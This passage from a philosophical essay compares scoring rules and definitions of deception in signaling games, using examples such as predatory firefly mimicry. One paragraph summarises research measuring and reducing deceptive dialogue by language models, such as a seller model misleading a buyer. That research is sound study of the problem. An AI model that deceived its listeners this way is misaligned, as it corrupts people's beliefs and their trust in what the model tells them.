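The scoring rules give every effect the same sign but different relative sizes. Under the Brier rule, an amphibious female's M1 harms the male almost as much as a terrestrial female's M1 helps him. Measured in bits, the harm is less than half the benefit.

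Skyrms applies the same divergence to the posterior and the prior, so the true state doesn't enter the calculation. For M1 in System 1.2, this gives

7/9 × log2(7/3) + 2/9 × log2(2/3) = 0.82

This number measures how far M1 moves the male's probabilities. It is 0.82 bits whichever type of female sent the signal, although M1 moves him towards the truth in one case and away from it in the other. It is never negative, so it can't show that a signal has misled anyone. In System 1.1, where M1 doesn't mislead, the corresponding number is only 0.58 bits.

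The essay *a criteron for deception*, on the forum LessWrong, defines deception using the logarithmic loss. A statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the hearer more surprised to learn what the speaker believes is true, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the hearer gives to that truth. A speaker who sincerely passes on a falsehood doesn't deceive, because she expects to make the hearer less surprised. If the speaker knows the true state and how the hearer will react, the expected rise in surprise is exactly the logarithmic loss. The definition doesn't apply to a firefly, because it refers to the speaker's expectations.

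### Why a calibrated receiver gains on average

Skyrms's 0.82 bits equal the male's average gain in the table. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, any signal that changes a calibrated receiver's probabilities makes them more accurate on average, so it can't mislead him in every state in which the sender uses it. The size of the average gain depends on the rule. If his prior is c and his posterior after M is b, the gain on the logarithmic rule is D(b, c), which is the quantity Skyrms calculates. On the Brier rule it is the squared straight-line distance between prior and posterior, which for M1 is (4/9)² + (1/9)² + (1/3)², or 0.321. Skyrms's measure of how far a signal moves the receiver's probabilities therefore also measures how much the signal improves them, but only on average and only if the receiver is calibrated.

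On average across all signals, the male gains 0.92 bits per encounter in System 1.1 and 1.08 in System 1.2. His average gain is also higher in System 1.2 under the Brier and spherical rules, even though females mislead him in 4 out of 27 encounters there and in none in System 1.1. In System 1.1, M1 never distinguishes terrestrial from amphibious females, whereas in System 1.2 both M1 and M2 do so imperfectly.

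The mathematics behind this guarantee predates the dispute over Skyrms's definition. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, credits Hilary Greaves and David Wallace with showing that updating by Bayes' rule minimises expected inaccuracy on every proper scoring rule. He traces the practical counterpart to I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for a decision-maker. These results are about a person choosing how to respond to evidence or whether to gather it. To apply them to signaling games, we need only assume that the receiver is calibrated, so that his expected inaccuracy equals his actual long-run average inaccuracy.

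Fallis and Lewis answer Skyrms's example against Kant by arguing that its signals don't mislead. The guarantee for calibrated receivers is more general because it rules out any other example of universal deception with calibrated receivers, whatever the payoffs and whether or not the system is an equilibrium.

A signal can mislead a calibrated listener most of the time and still improve the listener's accuracy on average. Suppose a leopard is nearby 1% of the time, and a monkey always gives the alarm when there is a leopard and one time in eleven when there isn't. The alarm then raises the probability of a leopard from 1% to 10%. Nine out of ten alarms are false, and each one reduces the listener's accuracy by 0.14 bits. The tenth increases it by 3.32 bits, which more than makes up for the other nine.

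An individual sender can also mislead every time. If 2/9 of the amphibious females in System 1.2 always send M1 and the rest always send M2, each female in the smaller group misleads every male who receives her signal. The guarantee applies only to the whole population of females on whose signals the male bases his probabilities.

An uncalibrated receiver has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two equally common types of female, and males have learned to give a probability of 0.9 to the type that each signal usually indicates. If all the females swap signals, every signal lowers the probability males give the true type from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The signals are universally misleading until the males adjust. Levinstein describes a man who is certain of every falsehood and gives no credence to any truth. Someone who knows this can learn the truth by asking his opinion and believing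 the opposite.

A predictable exaggeration also fails to deceive a receiver who allows for it. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) model a sender, such as a company manager, who wants investors to form a high estimate of some quantity. She incurs a lying cost for departing from the literally correct report, and a deception cost proportional to the squared distance between the investors' estimate and her own. Raising the deception cost makes her reports more biased but also more informative, and the investors correct for the bias. Unlike accuracy loss, the deception cost doesn't depend on a comparison with the prior, so a report can have one even if it brings investors closer to the truth than they were before.

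*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a measure close to accuracy loss to conversations between language models. One model plays a speaker, such as a seller trying to interest a buyer in a house, another plays the listener, and a third estimates the listener's beliefs about a set of yes-or-no facts. "Belief misalignment" is the increase in the total distance between those beliefs and the facts, divided by the number of things the speaker said. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues from four tasks for deceptiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with belief misalignment. The correlation was between 0.584 and 0.672 for three measures that judge the speaker's statements, and 0.738 for "deceptive regret", which, like Skyrms's divergence, measures how far beliefs move regardless of direction.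 Sixty dialogues are too few to show that misalignment matches the ratings better than regret does, but one example shows why direction matters. An honest seller who corrected a buyer's two mistaken beliefs scored 2 for regret, which is relatively high, and −0.67 for misalignment. A model trained to reduce misalignment in the house task had a misalignment score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model, but its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Misalignment uses absolute distance, which isn't strictly proper. In the published examples the estimated beliefs are all 0 or 1, which makes absolute and squared distances equal but also means that the measure misses smaller changes in confidence. The formal model of the listener assumes that he believes nearly everything he hears, so he isn't calibrated and a speaker could mislead him every time.

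### Comparing misleading signals

Even when two signals are misleading under every scoring rule, which one is worse may depend on the rule. Suppose S1 is true and the receiver starts with probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). One signal changes them to (0.2, 0.8, 0) and another to (0.18, 0.41, 0.41).

| Posterior | Brier loss | Loss in bits | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.613 | 0.74 | 0.335 |
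| (0.18, 0.41, 0.41) | 0.342 | 0.89 | 0.281 |

Under the Brier and spherical rules, the change to (0.2, 0.8, 0) is worse because it puts all of the receiver's error on one false state. Under the logarithmic rule, the other change is worse because it leaves the true state slightly less probable. With an even prior, then, the rules agree that both signals mislead but disagree about which one misleads more. A biologist may have to choose a rule to say which of two species is more deceptive.

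The rules can also disagree about which source of information is better on average. Levinstein imagines a fan, Alice, who gives her team a 0.5 chance of winning tonight. She could find out who is pitching, which would change her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or run an experiment that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise reveals nothing. If we score only her credence that the team will win, her expected Brier inaccuracy is 0.1875 after finding out who is pitching and 0.2 after the other experiment. The logarithmic rule reverses the order, giving about 0.56 for the pitcher and 0.55 for the other experiment. The Brier rule therefore favors finding out who is pitching, even though this would mislead her a quarter of the time and the other experiment never would.

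The scoring rules differ most in extreme cases. From an even prior over three states, a signal's Brier loss can't exceed 1.333 and its spherical loss can't exceed 0.577, but its logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Suppose a sender always sends M in S2 and never in S3. If she sends it one time in 99 in S1, M lowers the receiver's probability of S1 to 0.01, which is a logarithmic loss of 5.06 bits when S1 is the true state. If she sends it one time in 999,999, the probability falls to one in a million and the loss is 18.35 bits. The Brier loss rises only from 1.29 to 1.33.

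Whether this difference matters depends on whether the receiver will get more evidence before he acts. Suppose he later gets independent hints, each twice as likely if S1 is true as if it is false. To bring S1 back to at least its original probability of 1/3, he needs 6 hints if he starts from 0.01 and 19 if he starts from one in a million. The logarithmic loss reflects how much evidence he will need to recover. If he has to act at once, with no more evidence, he will usually do the same thing in both cases, and the Brier loss is a better measure of the damage.

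The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, but a calibrated receiver seldom loses many bits. If he loses k bits on receiving M in some state, that state's prior is 2^k times its posterior. The average ratio of prior to posterior over the occasions when M arrives is the sum of the priors of the states in which the sender uses M. That sum is at most 1, so he can lose k bits or more on at most one in 2^k of those occasions, which is about one in a thousand for a loss of ten bits.

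### Accuracy and payoff

A signal's effect on the receiver's accuracy can differ from its effect on what he gets. The following table gives the male's losses in Game 1 compared with having no signal. Without a signal, he would go to the water. Negative numbers are gains.

| System | Signal | Female | Accuracy loss in bits | Brier loss | Payoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | M1 | terrestrial | −0.58 | −0.167 | −8 |
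| 1.1 | M1 | amphibious | −0.58 | −0.167 | 2 |
| 1.2 | M1 | terrestrial | −1.22 | −0.568 | −8 |
| 1.2 | M1 | amphibious | 0.58 | 0.543 | 2 |
| 1.2 | M2 | terrestrial | 0.58 | 0.543 | −8 |
| 1.2 | M2 | amphibious | −1.22 | −0.568 | 2 |

He goes to the beach after each of the six signals, so he loses 2 points when an amphibious female sends M1 in either system, although the signal misleads him only in System 1.2. In that system, he gains 8 points when a terrestrial female misleads him with M2 and loses 2 points when an amphibious female informs him with it.

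In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes deception, which depends on how the receiver interprets a message, from damage, which depends on the message's consequences. He gives conditions under which deception must also be damaging. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (2023), he sets out to relate ways of ordering beliefs to the preferences of decision makers.

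A signal that moves the receiver straight towards the truth can't harm him, whatever decision he faces. Such a signal raises the true state's probability and reduces every false state's probability by the same factor, so his new probabilities are a mixture of his old ones and certainty about the true state. If he changes his act, the new act was no better than the old one by his old probabilities and is no worse by his new ones. Since the new probabilities differ only by the added weight on the true state, the new act must be at least as good as the old one in that state. By the same reasoning, a signal that moves him straight away from the truth can't help him.

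With only two states, every change in the receiver's beliefs is directly towards the truth or directly away from it, so a misleading signal never improves his choice. With three or more, most changes are neither, and whether they help depends on the decision. When an amphibious female sends M1 in System 1.1, the male's beliefs move closer to the truth, but the probability of one false state rises while that of the other falls, and this lowers his payoff in Game 1. M1 in System 1.2 misleads him about an amphibious female, but it would help him with a different decision. Suppose he must choose between the beach, which is worth 1 if the female isn't aquatic, and deep water, which is worth 3 if she is. He would choose deep water based on his prior and the beach after M1, so with an amphibious female M1 would raise his payoff from 0 to 1.

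Payoffs can also supply a measure of their own. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds it surprising that they play no part in Skyrms's informational analysis, since they show what the sender and receiver want to communicate. As part of an analysis based on rate-distortion theory, he defines the distortion of an act in a given state as

(highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

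where the highest and lowest payoffs are those of the same player across the whole game. The male's distortion when he takes an amphibious female to the beach is (10 − 8) / (10 − 0), or 0.2. It is the same in Systems 1.1 and 1.2, so this measure can't distinguish a signal that misleads him from one that only withholds information.

### Building scoring rules from decisions

Levinstein links scoring rules to decisions using a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. If she makes the wrong choice, she loses 3 more than she would have with the right one if it rains, and 2 more if it doesn't.

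These losses define a scoring rule. If it rains, any credence in rain of 2/5 or less gets a penalty of 3. If it stays dry, any credence above 2/5 gets a penalty of 2. All other cases get zero. The rule is proper because Alice can't lower her expected penalty by adopting a different credence. But it isn't strictly proper, since credences of 0.05 and 0.39 both lead her to leave the umbrella at home and so always get the same score.

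Now suppose she doesn't know which decisions she will face. Each decision has its own threshold q, and a function m(q) reflects how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold and how much is at stake. Adding up the costs over all thresholds gives a credence x the penalties

if the proposition is true: the integral from x to 1 of (1 − q) × m(q) dq

if the proposition is false: the integral from 0 to x of q × m(q) dq

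By Schervish's theorem, the result is always a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if m(q) is positive almost everywhere. In that case, even a small change in credence crosses some threshold that might matter, so it can lead to a different choice.

The familiar rules correspond to different weights. If m(q) = 2 for every threshold, the penalties are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier rule for a single proposition. If m(q) = 1 / [q × (1 − q)], the penalties are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the logarithmic rule. The spherical rule gives the most weight to thresholds near 1/2. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit because its weight grows without limit near 0 and 1.

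Levinstein thinks the spherical rule roughly suits a person's credence in rain, since decisions about umbrellas and picnics usually depend on whether rain is more likely than not. The logarithmic rule better suits a homeowner considering fire insurance, for whom a chance of 0.01 is very different from one of 0.0001. It doesn't fit her perfectly, though, because she has no practical reason to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million.

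Schervish's theorem covers one proposition at a time. To score a whole set of credences, Levinstein adds up the scores for each proposition, giving more weight to propositions the person is more likely to have to act on. This is a problem for Lewis and Fallis, who reject the usual additive rules for violating Elimination.

The male in Game 1 poses a more basic problem, because he has only one decision to make. A scoring rule built from that decision alone would set his inaccuracy at 10 minus his payoff from the act that is best given his probabilities. This rule is proper, so a signal can't lower a calibrated male's average payoff. But under it, an amphibious female who sends M1 misleads him as much in System 1.1 as in System 1.2, because he loses 2 in both. Fallis and Lewis set out to avoid this conclusion about System 1.1.

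Fallis and Lewis could avoid it by insisting on a strictly proper scoring rule, but Levinstein's practical argument for strict propriety applies to people who are broadly uncertain about which decisions they will face. It gives little support to a strictly proper rule for an animal that uses a signal for only one choice. Fallis and Lewis therefore need a reason other than the male's payoffs to care how accurate his probabilities are.

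## Mimicry that leaves the receiver better informed

Skyrms's own example of deception is a *Photuris* female who answers a *Photinus* male, lures him in and eats him. This case is awkward for the accuracy test because, once males have adjusted to the presence of these predators, the female's signal brings a male's probabilities closer to the truth even as it leads him to his death.

Zack Davis gives numbers for the case in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*. A male approaches a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and neither with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash the mating signal, so a flash makes him certain that he has found one. Then predators start to copy it. Males who haven't adjusted are still certain that any flash comes from a mate. If every predator flashes and the males become calibrated, a male who sees a flash assigns probability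 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. The table gives his inaccuracy when the patch contains a predator.

| Male's probabilities for mate, predator, neither | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), before any flash | 1.056 | 1.792 | 0.733 |
| (1, 0, 0), after a flash, if he hasn't adjusted | 2 | infinite | 1 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0), after a flash, if he is calibrated | 0.889 | 1.099 | 0.553 |

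On all three rules, the flash misleads the male who hasn't adjusted and informs the one who is calibrated.

Fallis and Lewis accept this result. For the calibrated male, the flash rules out one false state and leaves the other two in their original ratio, just as the empty cup does for the onlooker in the shell game, so if the cup isn't misleading, neither is the flash. They consider a test on which a signal could mislead without reducing accuracy, but object that it would count the empty cup as misleading too and would abandon Skyrms's idea that misleading information moves probabilities in the wrong direction. They point out that Skyrms himself offers a reading on which the predator's flash truthfully means "I am the kind who sends this signal." They agree that she is sneaky, but they don't think all sneaky behaviour is deception.

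Fallis and Lewis also say that the flash did mislead males when the mimicry began, because it then made a mate much more probable than a predator. Suppose that mates always flash and predators flash with probability e. In Davis's forest, a calibrated male's probability for a predator after a flash is e / (2 + e). This exceeds his prior of 1/6 once e is greater than 2/5, which is where the deception ends on the logarithmic rule. It ends at about 0.55 on the spherical rule and about 0.75 on the Brier rule. Their conclusion therefore doesn't require predators to flash as reliably as mates.

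This requires males to keep up with changes in how many predators flash. If their probabilities still reflect a time when only a fifth of predators flashed, they will assign a probability of 1/11 to a predator after seeing a flash. That is below the prior, so the flash misleads them even if all the predators now flash. The same flash may therefore be deceptive in a forest that the mimics have just reached but not in one where they have hunted for generations. The males that hovered near hunting females in the Mexican forest seemed to allow for predators, though this doesn't show that their caution matched the actual risk.

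### A lie that everyone expects

Davis asks whether the flash stops being deceptive once males take the predators into account. He compares this to a remark by an executive in the book *Moral Mazes*, who wondered whether a lie is still a lie when everyone knows that the speaker lies all the time. Davis doesn't much mind which word we use for the predator's behaviour, and he cites the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's suggestion that there may be no single concept behind our judgments about deception. But he thinks Fallis and Lewis miss an asymmetry. People naturally describe the flash as a mating signal that predators exploit, not as a signal that is two parts mating and one part luring, although the second description better fits the information it carries.

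Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, discuss monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees the pattern can't tell which of the two it has found. Artiga and Paternotte class this as hiding the truth, which they distinguish from deception. Suppose that a bird is equally likely to meet a monarch, a viceroy or a tasty butterfly without the pattern. Seeing the pattern changes its probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If mates, predators and empty patches were equally common, a flash would change a male firefly's probabilities in the same way. A test that uses only these probabilities must therefore classify the viceroy and the predatory firefly the same way. The cases differ in the receiver's response, because the bird does well to avoid either butterfly, while the male firefly benefits from approaching a flash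 only if it comes from a mate.

One reader of Davis's essay objected with a human example. In a certain population, 98% of people answer honestly when asked whether they are good or evil, and half of these are good. The other 2% are evil but claim to be good. You ask a stranger whether she is good, and she says yes. If she is an evil liar, your probability for the true state has risen from 2% to 3.9%, so you have become more accurate on the logarithmic rule. But even though you expected a few liars, your probability that she is good has risen from 49% to 96%, which is surely why she lied.

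Another reader's example shows how much depends on the list of states. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west of her. She asks a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses name the right direction, and the rest, who want to hinder her, name the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness sends her south. Her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and her probability for south from 1/4 to 2/3. Under the logarithmic rule she is better informed. Under the other two rules the witness has misled her, because her Brier inaccuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.889 and her spherical inaccuracy from 0.5 to 0.553.

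Now suppose each state also includes the witness's motive, which gives eight states instead of four. The answer "South" leaves two of them: the object is in the south and the witness is helpful, or it is in the north and the witness is hostile. The first was twice as probable as the second before the answer, and it still is. The answer has only ruled out the other six states, and the receiver's inaccuracy falls under all three rules. With eight states, the hostile witness is in the same position as the predatory firefly.

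We can divide the senders in any signaling system into types so finely that each type always sends the same signal, and count each type as a state. A signal then only rules out the types that don't send it, so on the logarithmic and spherical rules, no signal could mislead a calibrated receiver. Even M1 in System 1.2 would no longer mislead if the amphibious females who always send it counted as a separate type. Fallis and Lewis therefore need to limit how finely they divide the states.

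We could count states as separate only when their payoffs to the receiver differ. The seeker cares where the object is, not why the witness spoke, so the list should have four states, and under two of the three rules the witness misled her. The firefly's flash still informs the male, because a mate, a predator and an empty patch have different consequences for him if he approaches, and so remain separate states.

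### When mates are nine times as common

The conclusion about the firefly is less secure when the states don't start out equally probable, because the Brier rule can then count ruling out a false state as a loss of accuracy. If mates are nine times as common as predators and both always flash, a calibrated male who sees a flash assigns a probability of 0.9 to a mate, 0.1 to a predator and 0 to an empty patch, however often patches are empty. The table shows when this causes a loss of accuracy in a patch that contains a predator.

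| Probabilities before the flash | Brier inaccuracy before | Brier inaccuracy after | Gain on the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.05, 0.5) | 1.36 | 1.62 | 1 bit |
| (0.09, 0.01, 0.9) | 1.80 | 1.62 | 3.32 bits |

Under the Brier rule, the flash misleads the male if half of the patches are empty but informs him if nine tenths are empty. Under the logarithmic and spherical rules, it informs him in both cases.

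More generally, let b be the proportion of mates among the females that flash, and let a be the proportion of predators. When a predator flashes, she misleads the male on the Brier rule if the prior probability that a patch contains either kind of female is more than

(2 − 2b²) / (1 + a² + b²)

but less than 1. With nine mates to every predator, this threshold is about 0.21. In Davis's forest, with two mates to every predator, it is about 0.71, and the actual probability is only 0.5. If predators are at least as common as mates, no probability is high enough, and the flash never misleads on the Brier rule.

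Choosing the Brier rule doesn't solve the problem. It counts the predator as deceptive in the first forest, but for the wrong reason. After a flash, the males in both forests have the same probabilities, face the same choice and run the same one-in-ten risk of meeting a predator. The forests differ only in how often a male finds nothing, which has little to do with whether the predator deceives him when he does find her.

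### What else the predator could have signaled

So far, the baseline has been the male's own prior. One could instead compare his posterior with the probabilities he might have assigned if he were better informed. If he knew the truth, he would assign the predator a probability of 1, but after the flash he assigns it only 1/3. By that standard, the flash is deceptive even when it increases his accuracy. Fallis and Lewis list the biologist Marc Hauser, along with Chisholm and Feehan, among those who accept such a standard.

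Fallis and Lewis reply that this is only keeping someone in the dark, which makes the disagreement look partly verbal. But there is also a substantive reason to hesitate to use full knowledge as the baseline. Full knowledge is perfectly accurate, so every signal that leaves any doubt falls short of it, including the viceroy's wings, M1 in System 1.1, and the performer's lifting an empty cup when he knows where the ball is. A definition with this baseline would count the predator as deceptive, but it would also count nearly everyone who knows more than they reveal.

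Sobel uses a narrower baseline, which consists of the other messages that the sender could have sent. Let μ(· | m) be the receiver's probabilities after message m. If the true state is θ, then m is deceptive when there is a message n with μ(θ | n) > 0, a number p with 0 ≤ p < 1, and a distribution ρ with ρ(θ) = 0, such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

In words, the beliefs that m produces are a mixture of the beliefs that n would have produced and beliefs that give the true state zero probability. The condition μ(θ | n) > 0 excludes cases in which the receiver would have ruled out the true state whatever the message.

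Sobel also defines a message as strongly deceptive if there is a message n, producing different beliefs from m, and a number p with 0 ≤ p < 1, such that

μ(· | n) = p × μ(· | m) + (1 − p) × I(· | θ)

where I(· | θ) gives the true state probability 1. Here n would have left the receiver with beliefs on the straight line between those that m produces and the truth. With only two states the definitions pick out the same messages. With more, strong deception is rarer.

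Sobel proves that the first definition is equivalent to a test based on the ratio of each state's probability after m to its probability after n, for every state that n would leave possible. If the beliefs after m and n differ and no state has a lower ratio than the true one, m is deceptive.

This test gives the same results for Game 1 as Fallis and Lewis do. In System 1.2, an amphibious female who sends M1 could have sent M2. The ratio is 7/2 for the false state S1 and 2/7 for the true state S2, so M1 is deceptive. In System 1.1, her only alternative is M2, which would convince the male that she is aquatic. Because M2 gives the true state zero probability, it can't serve as the baseline, so M1 isn't deceptive.

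The two definitions disagree about System 3.2, which Fallis and Lewis regard as a clear case of deception. The amphibious female's M1 leaves the male with probabilities of (7/9, 2/9, 0), whereas M2 would have left him with (0, 5/12, 7/12). M1 gives the true state, S2, about 0.53 times the probability that M2 would have given it, but it gives S3 a probability of zero because it rules out an aquatic female. Neither message is closer to the truth in Sobel's sense, so M1 isn't deceptive by his definition.

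More surprisingly, the firefly's flash isn't deceptive under Sobel's definition either if her only alternative is to stay dark. When all predators flash, a dark patch convinces a calibrated male that nobody is there, so he would assign zero probability to the predator's presence if she stayed dark. When some predators stay dark, a dark patch could hold a predator or be empty, while a flash rules out an empty patch. A different baseline would make the flash deceptive only if the predator could send a more revealing signal.

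A *Photuris* female might have a more informative signal available. Suppose that *Photuris* females use another flash pattern with males of their own kind, and that *Photinus* males recognise it. That pattern would give a *Photinus* male the probabilities (0, 1, 0). Her imitation of his species would then be strongly deceptive, with p = 0 in Sobel's formula. A commenter on Davis's essay similarly argued that the predator chose the mates' signal when any other would have told the male more about her.

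This solution brings back the problem of withholding. Sobel explicitly calls it deceptive to reveal only part of the truth when full disclosure is feasible. If amphibious females in System 1.1 acquired a signal that identified them, their use of M1 would become deceptive, although M1 would carry the same information as before. Anyone who sees their behaviour as mere reticence will find that hard to accept.

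The definition also depends on how a receiver would interpret signals he may never have received. Bayes' rule gives no posterior for a signal that nobody sends. In some of Sobel's examples, whether an equilibrium message is deceptive depends on how the receiver would interpret an unused one. People share a language, so a sincere "I am a predator" has a fairly predictable effect on them. To apply the definition to fireflies, we would have to know how males respond to a flash pattern that predators have no reason to show them.

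Sobel's definition of deception doesn't require the sender to benefit. He calls a message that deceives for the sender's benefit a bluff, which is closer to what Fallis and Lewis mean by a deceptive signal. Requiring a benefit wouldn't solve the problem with withholding information, since the amphibious females benefit from withholding it.

### The content of the flash

Another way to show that the predator deceives is to give the flash a meaning and ask whether it is true. If the flash means "there is a mate here", it is false when a predator sends it, however well males have adjusted. But if its meaning covers every possibility the flash leaves open, it means "there is a mate or a predator here", which is true every time. Artiga and Paternotte reject this second reading because they think an adequate theory of content can't make a deceptive signal true by giving it a disjunctive meaning.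 The theory has to explain why the mates' use of the flash determines its meaning and the predators' use doesn't.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao distinguish the information a signal carries from its content, which depends on how the actions it leads to help keep the signaling going. Males continue to approach flashes because they often find mates there. Meetings with predators have the opposite effect, since a male who is eaten leaves no more offspring who approach flashes. On this theory, the flash is therefore naturally taken to mean "mate". In System 1.1, by contrast, a male who takes the sender of M1 to the beach gets 8 whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. Both kinds of meeting sustain his response, so the content of M1 can cover both.

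Shea and colleagues' example of genuine deception has only two states, because a male is either high-quality or low-quality. If low-quality males sent the costly signal as often as high-quality ones, it would carry no information, so females would stay at their prior and lose no accuracy. From the firefly's signal, a male learns only about whether the patch is empty. If he already knows that some female is there, he also stays at his prior, because the signal doesn't help him tell a mate from a predator.

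*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes Skyrms and Barrett's proposal that a signal gets its propositional content from the branches of a game in which sender and receiver both want to communicate. The branches arise because nature first decides what kind of sender the receiver will meet. A *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male both gain if he finds her, so the flash gets its meaning in their branch, and the predator uses it falsely in another. Davis compares deception to a hole, which can't exist without material around it. If no sender and receiver shared an interest in the flash, it would have no meaning for the predator to exploit.

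This proposal has less clear implications for Game 1, where the players' interests coincide only in part. An amphibious female and a male both prefer the beach to dry land, but he would rather be in the water. If partial agreement is enough, M1 in System 1.1 can mean "terrestrial or amphibious" and is true. If the players must agree completely about the best act, only the aquatic branch qualifies, and M1 would have no content because aquatic females never send it.

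Birch reaches a similar verdict on the firefly without requiring a false proposition. On his account, a deceptive signal makes the receiver behave in a way that is beneficial in a different type of situation, and it does so only by raising the probability of that situation from the receiver's standpoint. A *Photinus* male approaches because the flash has raised the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, and approaching is beneficial only if a mate is there. It doesn't matter that the probability of a predator has also doubled. A bird that avoids a viceroy isn't deceived on this account, since avoiding an unpleasant butterfly is the right response to its actual situation. In an earlier paper, from 2014, Birch also proposed that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which different states have different signals.

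### Fallis and Lewis's later account

Two years after accepting that the calibrated firefly isn't deceived, Fallis and Lewis returned to the problem in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021). They start from the same observation about probabilities. A receiver who gets a mimic's signal learns something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. So he isn't misled in the usual sense, and mimicry doesn't qualify as deception on the traditional definition, although it is a standard example of it. They propose a new account of propositional content in sender-receiver games, meant to explain how mimicry misleads the receiver after all.

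Their central idea is that content depends on "which signalers are okay with honesty". Applied to fireflies, this gives the asymmetry Davis was looking for. A *Photinus* female loses nothing if the male knows exactly what she is, whereas a *Photuris* female would lose her meal. If only the first kind of signaler determines the content, the flash means "*Photinus* female", and it is false whenever a predator sends it.

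The idea also must not count withholding information as deception, a mistake for which Fallis and Lewis criticise earlier definitions of deception and earlier accounts of content. For example, if M1 in System 1.1 meant "terrestrial", an amphibious female who sent it to withhold her exact type would be sending a falsehood. Terrestrial and amphibious females would each get 2 instead of 10 if they revealed their exact type. Neither is more willing to be honest than the other, so there is no reason to let one of them determine the meaning of M1. If it means "terrestrial or amphibious", both can send it truthfully.

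Artiga and Paternotte report that Fallis and Lewis extend the account to mimics of lifeless objects by treating the object, such as a twig, as a "degenerate sender" with constant interests. A stick insect has something to lose if a bird recognises it for what it is and a twig does not, so the comparison works as it does for the fireflies.

However, willingness to be honest can't be the whole test of deception. In Game 3, amphibious and terrestrial females would each get 10 if the male knew their type, so both would welcome honesty. If that were enough for both types to count towards the meaning of M1, M1 would mean "terrestrial or amphibious", and an amphibious female who sent it in System 3.2 would be telling the truth. Yet M1 makes the male's probabilities less accurate there, and Fallis and Lewis used it as a clear case of deception. Either "okay with honesty" has to take account of the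 signals a female actually has, or the accuracy test is still needed alongside the content test.

The 2021 paper withdraws the 2019 verdict that the predator's flash isn't deceptive at equilibrium, but not the calculation behind it. Its highlights still describe mimics' signals as "not actually misleading", while its abstract says the paper will explain how mimicry misleads and deceives the receiver. These statements are compatible if "misleading" has two senses. The flash gives the male a false message without moving his whole distribution away from the truth.

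We can connect the two senses by scoring the male only on whether the signal's content is true. In Davis's forest, the flash raises his probability for a mate from 1/3 to 2/3. If a predator is there, his probability for the correct answer, that there is no mate, falls from 2/3 to 1/3. With only two possible answers, he becomes less accurate under every truth-directed scoring rule. The two forests with nine mates to every predator also no longer give conflicting results, because his probability for the correct answer falls to 0.1 in both, from 0.55 in one and 0.91 in the other. By this measure, M1 in System 1.1 still informs him, since its content is true and his probability for that content rises from 2/3 to 1.

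This still uses accuracy to measure misleading, but it loses one advantage of the original repair, which could judge a signal without assigning it a meaning. Skyrms wanted a definition based on information for this reason, and he contrasted it with definitions that rely on "imputed propositional content that is false". Now we have to know what the senders want the receiver to know before we can say whether a signal misled it. This is easy for fireflies, but for bacteria, or for a population whose members' interests partly conflict, it may be as hard as deciding whether the signal is deceptive in the first place.

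Artiga and Paternotte note that mimicry can also persist where the model doesn't live. Suppose that *Photinus* females vanish from a forest but males continue to arrive from elsewhere, still expecting mates in a third of the patches and predators in a sixth. A predator's flash still moves these males' expectations to (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is closer to the truth than their initial expectations, so the accuracy test still doesn't classify the flash as deceptive. But no signaler left in the forest would do well by being honest. To call the flash false, the content account would have to base its meaning on females in other forests or in the past.

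## Definitions that do not require the receiver to be misled

The calibrated firefly is a problem for Fallis and Lewis because they hold that a deceptive signal must mislead. Other philosophers define deception so that a signal can be deceptive even when it informs the receiver. Fallis and Lewis test two of these definitions on System 1.2, where they regard an amphibious female's M1 as a clear case of deception that any definition should cover.

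### Uses that would undermine the signaling system

Godfrey-Smith starts from one of Skyrms's examples, in which a male vervet monkey gives false alarm calls to interfere with a rival's arrival. Other monkeys respond to the call because it usually means that a predator is near, and they would stop responding if false calls became common enough. Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes uses of a signal that help maintain the arrangement between senders and receivers from uses that would undermine it if they were more common, and he counts only the undermining uses as deceptive. He considers the predatory firefly's flash deceptive, but he finds no deceptive use of M1 in System 1.1, because amphibious females do as much to maintain the arrangement as terrestrial ones.

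Fallis and Lewis propose a formal test for whether sending a signal M in a state S is deceptive. The test raises the probability that the sender sends M in S and keeps the rest of her rule fixed. If some other act eventually becomes a better response to M than the receiver's current one, then sending M in S is a non-maintaining use, and so deceptive.

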